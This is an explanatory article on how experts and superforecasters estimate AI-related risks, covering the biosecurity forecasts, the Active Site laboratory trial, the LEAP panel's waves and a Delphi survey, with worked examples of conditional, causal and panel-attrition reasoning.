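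A reference class is a set of similar past cases, such as the other drivers in a city when an insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that data on present harms can't replace a reference class, because they describe only today's technology.

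Theory is useful for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions weak, and such estimates don't address whether humans would stay in control.

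The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record, which can't settle the matter because skill on other questions may not carry over. The accuracy check a year later supported this part of the objection, since it found no link between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. They conclude that the probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

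Their objection is partly political. They believe that a government needs reasons its citizens could accept before it restricts their freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models. They don't object to forecasting as research or to forecasts of measurable AI progress. They also suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to become forecasters, which would raise the estimates. The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% is well below the experts' 3%, but it would still be far too high if the true risk were one in a million.

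Molly Hickman, a Metaculus product manager who had worked on both of the institute's studies, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that probabilities make forecasters accountable, complement written descriptions of scenarios, and can be useful for policy even when events are rare or unique. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief even without a record of similar events. They don't deny that people can assign such probabilities, but ask why anyone else should accept them.

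A reader of their essay raised a stronger objection. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a prediction about the same unprecedented event. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know which policies would raise it. They answer this kind of objection by saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. Someone who thinks developers of a dangerous technology should have to show it is safe will reject that answer, and forecasts cannot settle the disagreement.

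Another reader asked what a forecast of AI catastrophe assumes about prevention. It includes a guess about how hard people will work to prevent the disaster. The chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it is well defined, but AI has no equivalent because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of developing them. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because governments had started to pay attention, so governments would be mistaken to treat those lower estimates as a reason to stop paying attention.

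One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity will die is 1% or 25%, since both are much too high. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this reasoning dangerous because, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% forecast could seem to justify stopping AI development, and they think no method supports that forecast.

In October 2026, Harford asked what the forecasts are for. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford doubted that even an accurate number would be enough. He described a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the company had not seriously considered whether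 that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

A probability of AI catastrophe has the same limitation, because a government can't use it to decide whether to prepare for an engineered disease, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The written reasons from the XPT and the list of cruxes are more useful, since they describe ways a disaster could happen and signs that it was becoming more likely. Harford (2023) had already argued in *What makes a good prophecy?* that a forecast doesn't need to be accurate to be useful, if it makes people consider different futures and prepare for them. By that standard, the institute's studies could be worthwhile even if every probability in them is wrong. But a government whose limited resources force it to choose between preparing for a pandemic and preparing for an AI disaster still needs some idea of which is more likely.

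## The biosecurity study: risk forecasts that depend on what AI can do

It is too early to check whether participants in the adversarial collaboration will change their forecasts as they said they would. But in a study of epidemics from the same institute, one of the conditions forecasters were asked to consider came true within months. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They also asked how this probability would change if AI gained certain abilities, and if governments and companies introduced safeguards.

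The table shows the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

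If the yearly risk stayed at 0.3%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be 3%, and at 1.5% it would be 14%. The safeguards would remove about 90% of the increase in yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.25%. They include protection against users who try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, and a legal duty for companies that make genetic material to check their customers and orders.

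The troubleshooting test was one of thirteen scenarios about AI's abilities, and several others led to similar forecasts. The increases in forecast risk can't be added up, because someone who expects AI to pass two tests at about the same time learns little from the second result after seeing the first.

The experts gave a higher forecast if AI got a good test score (1.5%) than if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus (1.25%). This is odd, because the second event seems much closer to an actual attack. The two answers don't break the coherence rule, since neither event contains the other, and with 46 experts the gap could easily be chance.

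The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts', unlike in the XPT, where the two groups' medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 differed almost sixfold. Individual forecasters probably disagreed far more than the two groups did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters a slightly broader question. Their median was also 0.3%, but the middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference that is much larger than a fivefold change in the median.

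### How conditional and overall forecasts fit together

The formula the institute used for cruxes, p = c p₁ + (1 − c) p₀, also applies here. Now p is the overall risk of an epidemic, c is the chance that AI meets the benchmark, p₁ is the risk if it does, and p₀ is the risk if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1.5% if AI meets the benchmark and 0.2% if it doesn't (an invented figure), and sees a 10% chance of AI meeting it. The overall risk is then:

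0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.33%

Once AI meets the benchmark, c is 100%, and a consistent forecaster should put the risk at 1.5%. The forecast should start rising before then if the forecaster sees progress toward the benchmark. When the chance of meeting the benchmark reaches 50%, the overall risk should already be 0.85%.

Since p₀ in the formula can't be negative, a forecaster who gave both published medians, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI met the benchmark, can't have put the chance of meeting it above 20%. Even 20% is too high, because it would mean that a human-caused epidemic was impossible unless AI met the benchmark. Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as human-caused, and these could happen without AI. If the risk when AI didn't meet the benchmark was half the overall figure, or 0.15%, the chance of meeting it was about 11%.

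Forecasters can test their answers by working out how likely it is, if an epidemic happens, that AI had met the benchmark beforehand. In the invented example, 0.15 of the 0.33 percentage points come from futures in which AI meets the benchmark, so that probability is 45% for an epidemic in 2028. A forecaster who finds that too high should lower the 1.5% or the 10%, or raise the 0.2%.

As with the Ragnarök questions on Metaculus, these calculations are valid for one person's beliefs but not necessarily for group medians.

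### The benchmark AI had already reached

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio developed. Most participants expected that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on it until after 2030.

The institute collected the forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Nobody had yet measured how well teams of virologists did on the test. Williams and colleagues decided to measure this after seeing how strongly the forecasts depended on it. In March, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant to test experts working together, since earlier comparisons had used virologists working alone (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). The results showed that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had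 probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

Forecasters had to guess the virologists' score as well as the AI's. Those who expected a long wait may have underestimated AI, overestimated how much teamwork would help the virologists, or both. The XPT results suggest that underestimating AI was at least part of the reason, since superforecasters and experts in the XPT had also expected slower progress on language-model tests than actually occurred.

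AI passed the benchmark almost a year before the date in the question, which asked about test results in the first quarter of 2026. The baseline of 0.3% is now out of date for anyone who also answered 1.5%, because it included a large chance that AI would still be below the benchmark at that date. A forecaster who thought the early pass meant faster progress in general might go above 1.5%.

The result also casts doubt on the forecasters' judgment. They were wrong by at least five years about a test in their own field, although we can't infer from this whether they were too worried or not worried enough about what would follow.

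### Did forecasters revise as they said they would?

The institute told TIME it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their forecasts had risen as their earlier answers implied. It doesn't appear to have published the results.

The closest available evidence comes from a survey of 77 forecasters by Parry and colleagues (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists). The project began after Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, approached the institute in August 2025, when the benchmark result was already public. The new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the forecasts should have been at least as high as those for deaths alone. But the median was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline, and at least three quarters of the forecasters answered 1% or less.

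This doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the two surveys had different samples. Even the original experts could have had good reasons to depart from 1.5%. A conditional forecast is the probability someone should assign if the only relevant thing they learn is that the condition is true, but by late 2025 forecasters had learned much more.

They might, for example, have changed their minds about the test. Suppose a forecaster thought in January 2025 that an early pass was equally likely to mean that AI was becoming a capable laboratory adviser, with an epidemic risk of 2.7%, or that the test was a poor guide to practical help, with a risk of 0.3%. The conditional forecast would then be 1.5%. Later evidence for the second explanation would justify going back to 0.3%, but the early pass alone would not, because the 1.5% already allowed for the possibility that the test was a poor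 guide.

AI companies had also begun to restrict dangerous answers, which could justify a forecast below 1.5%. Another explanation is that people are inconsistent, and give higher probabilities when a question describes a frightening development than when they later see it in the news. The original survey may have encouraged participants to change their answers by asking how much each ability would change the risk.

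### The laboratory trial

Active Site's randomised controlled trial provided some evidence about whether AI gives novices practical help. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

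Before they saw the results, the 77 forecasters predicted both shares.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, so the virologists' poor performance could be partly due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their samples at random, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time.

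In the trial, five of 76 people with the internet alone succeeded, as did four of 77 who also had language models. With so few successes, a 95% confidence interval for the second group runs from about 1% to 13%. The trial therefore ruled out the 27% that the median forecaster expected, but it could have missed a modest benefit.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Their median forecast of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

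Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts based on hypothetical trial results. The median forecast of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if 50% did. For a repeat of the trial with newer models, the forecasters gave 0.7% if the success rate was 25% with language models and 5% without. These answers suggest that the forecasters thought the trial was relevant to the risk, but that a fivefold improvement in novices' success would only roughly double it.

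The conditional forecasts don't fit the overall forecasts very well. One person's overall forecast must be between their lowest and highest conditional forecasts. After seeing the results, most forecasters expected between 6% and 7.5% of the language-model group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, so their overall forecasts should have been slightly above 0.3%, but the median was 0.2%. The gap is small and could come from combining different people's answers, but it is also what one would expect if hypothetical questions raise forecasts.

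The forecasts were closer together in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues interpret as a growing consensus. But participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may have moved towards the group without finding the new evidence persuasive.

The first study's participants underestimated AI's score on a written test, and the second study's overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. These errors suggest that test scores were a weaker sign of danger than the forecasters behind the 1.5% figure assumed. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's directors, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) also discusses the gap between benchmark scores and risk. The trial doesn't settle the question for current models, which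 are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

TIME reported the original study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely" and compared the new risk with that of a year earlier. But the 0.3% was a forecast for 2028 that took into account both futures where AI passes the benchmark and futures where it doesn't, not an estimate of the risk before AI passed it. The larger problem is that "make" implies AI causes the whole increase. The experts forecast the risk in a future where AI passes the benchmark, not how much the ability to pass it would add to the risk.

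Suppose, using the numbers from the earlier example, that there are only two possible futures. In one, which has a 10% chance, AI progresses quickly in every field and the risk of an epidemic is 1.5%. In the other, AI progresses slowly and the risk is 0.2%. AI passes the virology test only in the fast future, but most of the additional danger there comes from other abilities, such as planning. If developers removed only the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments, the risk in the fast future might fall from 1.5% to 1.3%. The causal effect of that ability would then be 0.2 percentage points, although the conditional forecasts differ by 1.3 points.

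The result is still useful as a warning sign, because a passed test shows which future we are in. But a government would need the smaller number to know how much safer a ban on virology advice would make people. The same distinction applies to forecasts that depend on overall AI progress, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, where forecasters said faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

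A conditional forecast can also understate a causal effect. If an impressive test result alarmed governments into improving their defences, the forecast would reflect both the danger from AI and the benefit of those defences.

The forecasts about safeguards have the same ambiguity. Countries that require companies to check orders of genetic material may also have better disease surveillance, which could be part of the reason the risk is low there. Or these countries may have passed the requirement after a narrow escape, which would suggest that attackers were already active. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is the effect of the safeguards only if participants imagined the same world with and without them.

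Written reasons would help show how each participant understood the question, but in biosecurity they could spread dangerous information. The XPT organisers therefore asked about catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens without collecting reasons, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*.

Estimating AI's causal effect on risk requires an explicit comparison in which only AI capability changes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts this with a simple model based on past cases, expert judgement and similar events. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a dangerous pathogen by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about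 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed it gave similar median estimates. Readers can change any of the model's inputs and recalculate, but several inputs are judgements.

Forecasters can also answer a causal question directly if they are told what decides whether the condition is met. For example, they could imagine that a coin toss determines whether governments require checks on orders of genetic material. The outcome of the toss would reveal nothing about how competent those governments were or whether an attack had already frightened them, so any difference between the forecasts with and without checks would be the expected effect of the checks. Active Site similarly assigned language models at random in its trial, but it could measure only their effect on laboratory tasks. People still have to judge how much that effect changes the risk of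 an epidemic.

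## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: asking the same experts again

The forecasters in the laboratory study answered twice. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members receive five or six questions about AI roughly every month. The institute plans to continue the panel for at least three years and to repeat some questions to see whether members change their minds.

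### Who is on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, which the institute calls waves. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

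The institute wanted experts that policymakers were likely to consult, so it made lists of highly cited researchers, staff at leading AI companies, economists who study technology and people at think tanks. Of the roughly 4,000 people on these lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. Most of the other 59 experts probably joined on a colleague's recommendation.

With so few taking part, the results could be skewed if people with certain views were keener to answer. Some 28% of the experts had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement whose members often work on catastrophic risks, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for this by weighting the answers. To bring 28% down to 14%, it would count each answer from the first group about half and every other answer about 1.2 times. (In practice it adjusts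 for age, gender, continent and several other traits at once.)

The weighting hardly changed the results of the first three waves, which were about AI progress, science and adoption, but it could matter more for questions about catastrophes. The institute counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk as tied to Effective Altruism, so the weights halve the influence of people who study these risks. This reduces bias if they chose the field because they were already worried, but it discounts expertise if they became worried by studying it.

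The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by another 4% between the second and third, when the panel lost 7.2% of its policy specialists but only 1.7% of its economists. By spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first and eighth waves, about two-thirds of the 399 at launch. The institute's post on Wave 9 doesn't include the number of respondents.

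Experts receive $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys. They can also win prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Together with the public, they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation.

For most numerical questions, panelists give a low, a middle and a high estimate. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's estimates and split the total variance of the forecasts into two parts:

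total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

The two parts are almost equal, at 49% and 51%, so the experts' individual uncertainty is about as large as the disagreement between them. On one question, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

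### Forecasts of AI harm in Wave 9

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In the XPT, superforecasters had been less worried than experts, but the events in question were far deadlier. Panelists most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

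If the event does happen, the experts also gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by their 62% probability for the event gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A constant risk of about 4% a year would give roughly the same figures, so the experts don't seem to expect the yearly risk to grow much as AI spreads.

Metaculus users are far more pessimistic. In autumn 2025 they gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would kill 1,000 people or cost $200 billion before 2032. Almost any such malfunction would also count under LEAP's question, which has a lower threshold and includes deliberate attacks. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody has broken the coherence rule, but LEAP's 16% and Metaculus's 40% can't both be good forecasts.

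In the same wave, the institute asked the experts how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. With no assumption about the speed of AI progress, their median forecasts were reportedly 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute also asked for forecasts under particular scenarios, including a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

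| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute described the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario. The 2030 ratio is so large because the median for slow progress is only 0.08%. If that median had been 0.2%, the ratio would have been five, and few people can tell those two probabilities apart.

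Like the biosecurity forecasts, the table compares two futures without isolating the effect of faster progress. For example, the panel's experts expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 was slow, and $31 billion if it was rapid. AI systems built in 2029 can't cause fraud in 2026, but a forecaster who knew they were coming could infer something about the AI of 2026.

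The experts attributed most of the extra danger from rapid progress to AI itself. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and AI's 10% is two-thirds of that. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%. The risk from everything else is then about 5% in both scenarios. Some panelists doubted that anyone could separate the causes like this, because AI is becoming part of every route to a catastrophe.

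The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

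The overall forecasts limit how likely a consistent forecaster can think the rapid scenario is. For 2050, the risk is 5% if progress is rapid and presumably at least 1% otherwise, so an overall forecast of 2% allows at most a 25% chance of rapid progress:

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

The same calculation for 2030 gives a limit of 24%.

### A forecast of a vote, reported as a belief

The panel's first wave seemed to confirm that limit. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the experts had answered a different question. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. Following up another reader's objection, titotal pointed out that this is a forecast of a vote. The expected share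 of votes for "rapid" is:

expected share = p a + (1 − p) b

Here p is the chance that progress really is rapid, a is the share of panelists who will say so if it is, and b is the share who will say so even if it isn't. Forecasters with very different beliefs about these three values can give the same answer.

| Chance of rapid progress (p) | Say "rapid" if it is (a) | Say "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Expected share |
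|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 20% | 23% |
| 12% | 80% | 15% | 23% |
| 21% | 90% | 5% | 23% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores this question by squared error, so forecasters do best by stating the expected share. If it scored by the absolute difference between forecast and result, the best answers in these three cases would be 20%, 15% and 5%, the share in the more likely future in each case.

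The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fix the data, because some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, as one superforecaster on the panel said he had. The description of the scenarios took up more than three pages, so panelists could easily have forgotten the exact question by the end.

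The researchers asked about a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's answers and score the forecasts. They also replied that their main findings were based on many other questions. titotal suggested asking panelists for both their own probability and the vote they expect, so that the first shows what they believe and the second can be scored.

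Another critic objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose "slow" as the closest match.

A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on Wave 8, can be misread in a similar way. According to the heading, most experts expect artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. The survey question was whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and 2050 was the median date if it happened. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 80% × 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

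### Changed minds or a changed sample

In 2022, the XPT's 30 AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. LEAP's experts reportedly put it at 5% in 2026. The lower figure doesn't show that any expert became less worried, because the institute recruited the two groups differently, and LEAP's includes economists and policy specialists.

The same problem arises within one survey if people come and go, as in this example with four imaginary experts.

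| | First survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1% | – |
| Emil | 2% | 2% |
| Farah | 6% | 6% |
| Goran | – | 10% |
| Average | 3% | 6% |

The average doubles from 3% to 6%, although nobody has changed their forecast. In a panel, researchers can separate the causes because they know who answered each survey. Emil and Farah average 4% in both surveys, so none of the rise comes from experts changing their minds. Dana's forecast lowered the first average from 4% to 3%, and Goran's raises the second from 4% to 6%. Dana's departure therefore accounts for one percentage point of the rise and Goran's arrival for two.

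LEAP first repeated a question in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists spread 100% over the levels AI might reach by 2040, and the institute calculated each person's expected level as a weighted average. Someone who put 60% on level 8 and 40% on level 7 would have an expected level of 7.6.

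These are the averages for people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered each time, so new members can't explain the rise. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts and closed about half the gap between the two groups. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

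Among all the experts who answered, the estimated chance of AI reaching level 9 or higher also rose, from 32% in the first wave to 35% in Wave 8. Without the matched answers, it would be hard to know whether that three-point rise was meaningful.

Matching covers only the participants who stayed in the panel, and they may follow AI more closely than those who left. It also can't distinguish a considered change of mind from a careless answer. Among participants who answered twice, 74% gave a second forecast within one level of their first, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

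Random variation could produce most of those large moves. Suppose nobody's real opinion changed, but each answer varied around it with a standard deviation of about 0.63 levels. The difference between two answers would then have a standard deviation of 0.89, and 26% of people would move by more than one level, 13% up and 13% down. The actual figures, 15% and 11%, aren't far from that.

Averaging removes most of this kind of noise. At least 204 of the 264 matched panelists were experts, so a standard deviation of 0.89 gives their average change a standard error of about 0.06. Their average rose by 0.20, more than three times that. Some experts had come to expect more from AI, though the data can't show which ones. But averaging would not remove the effect of a shared mood. If a week of impressive AI news made everyone slightly more excited when they answered, the average would rise without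 any lasting change of opinion.

A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), suggests that a panel like this may help separate real updating from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. Two surveys nine months apart can't separate updating from noise for individual experts, because both news and noise affect the second answer. If the institute also asked some panelists the same question again after a week or two, it could measure the noise directly.

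The institute doesn't appear to have repeated the Wave 9 question on catastrophes yet, so nobody can say whether the panel's forecasts of that risk are rising or falling.

### The panel's record on AI progress

LEAP's forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP panelist, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with the results.

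| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helps | 60% chance by 2040 (median expert) | OpenAI published an AI solution in September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
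| Share of work assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The panel also made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, of which people had solved only one. OpenAI published its AI solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, about 14 years before the forecast deadline. A 60% forecast that AI would solve one by the deadline earns a fairly good Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect how early the solution came. A quarter of the experts had put the chance below 30%.

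The third forecast was out of date almost immediately. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and the record was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos, an increase that covered most of the progress the median expert expected for the rest of the year.

Todd expected more progress than most panelists but was still too cautious. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. He blames part of his error on how he read the trend. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score has just gone from 5% to 10%, adding five points per step gives a forecast of 20% after two more steps, while doubling at each step gives 40%.

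He may have erred in the other direction when he forecast $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

Other forecasters did better on similar tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other benchmarks were fairly close, and one for AI research tasks was about right. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills and the benchmark most relevant to the cyberattacks that LEAP's panelists fear.

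The panel's misses are too closely related to count as a long track record. Rapid progress in reasoning explains the results in both mathematics and programming, as well as several of the XPT's errors. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, although he included his own failures.

A reader who thinks the panel underestimates AI progress can adjust its catastrophe forecasts by giving more weight to the rapid scenario. If rapid progress has a 60% chance and slow progress 40%, the risk by 2050 is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%, instead of 2%. Even certainty about rapid progress raises it only to 5%. To reach a much higher forecast, the reader would also have to believe that the panel underestimates how dangerous such AI would be, and the panel's errors on benchmarks are not direct evidence of that.

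Forecasts of AI's effects on society may be more relevant to harm than forecasts of test scores. The panel underestimated AI use at work by less than a third. It correctly expected no large economic effects, though that was the easy answer. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with impressive records of forecasting AI earned them on technical questions, often by extending straight lines on graphs. How AI turns out increasingly depends on politics, the economy and culture, which these forecasters have predicted less well.

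### Why another expert study gives about 20%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) seems to put the danger far higher than LEAP does. It reports a Delphi survey of 272 AI specialists from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. In a Delphi survey, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them.

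For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They first assumed that governments and companies would add no new protections against AI risks. Under that assumption, they gave the catastrophic level an average probability of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Both are about 70 times the 0.3% that LEAP reported for a global catastrophe by 2030.

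Most of the gap comes from the different definitions of catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi study's definition required a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy, privacy or human rights. LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion is a closer comparison, and the experts' answers to it imply a probability of about 16% by 2031. That is similar to the Delphi figure, but it would be lower if the question left out accidents that kill 50 people and cost little.

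Sentinel's forecasts suggest that the financial threshold alone could account for much of the 21%. In April 2026, its team gave a 5% chance that a cyberattack would cause at least $78 billion in damage within a year, with or without AI. If that risk stayed the same for five years, the chance of at least one such attack would be 23%.

Participants rated the harm from each risk over the whole period, so some may not have had a single disaster in mind. LEAP's experts expect Americans to report $25 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progress is slow. Over five years, the losses would total well over $100 billion. Anyone who attributed most of those losses to AI could rate the harm as catastrophic without expecting one large attack. Saeri and colleagues had raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because existing harms already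 exceeded that amount.

The Delphi study's number is also higher because it is a mean, while LEAP reports medians for these questions. If eight experts say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their participants disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, which is when the two measures differ most. The five levels may also have had an effect, since a participant who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give the catastrophic level 20%.

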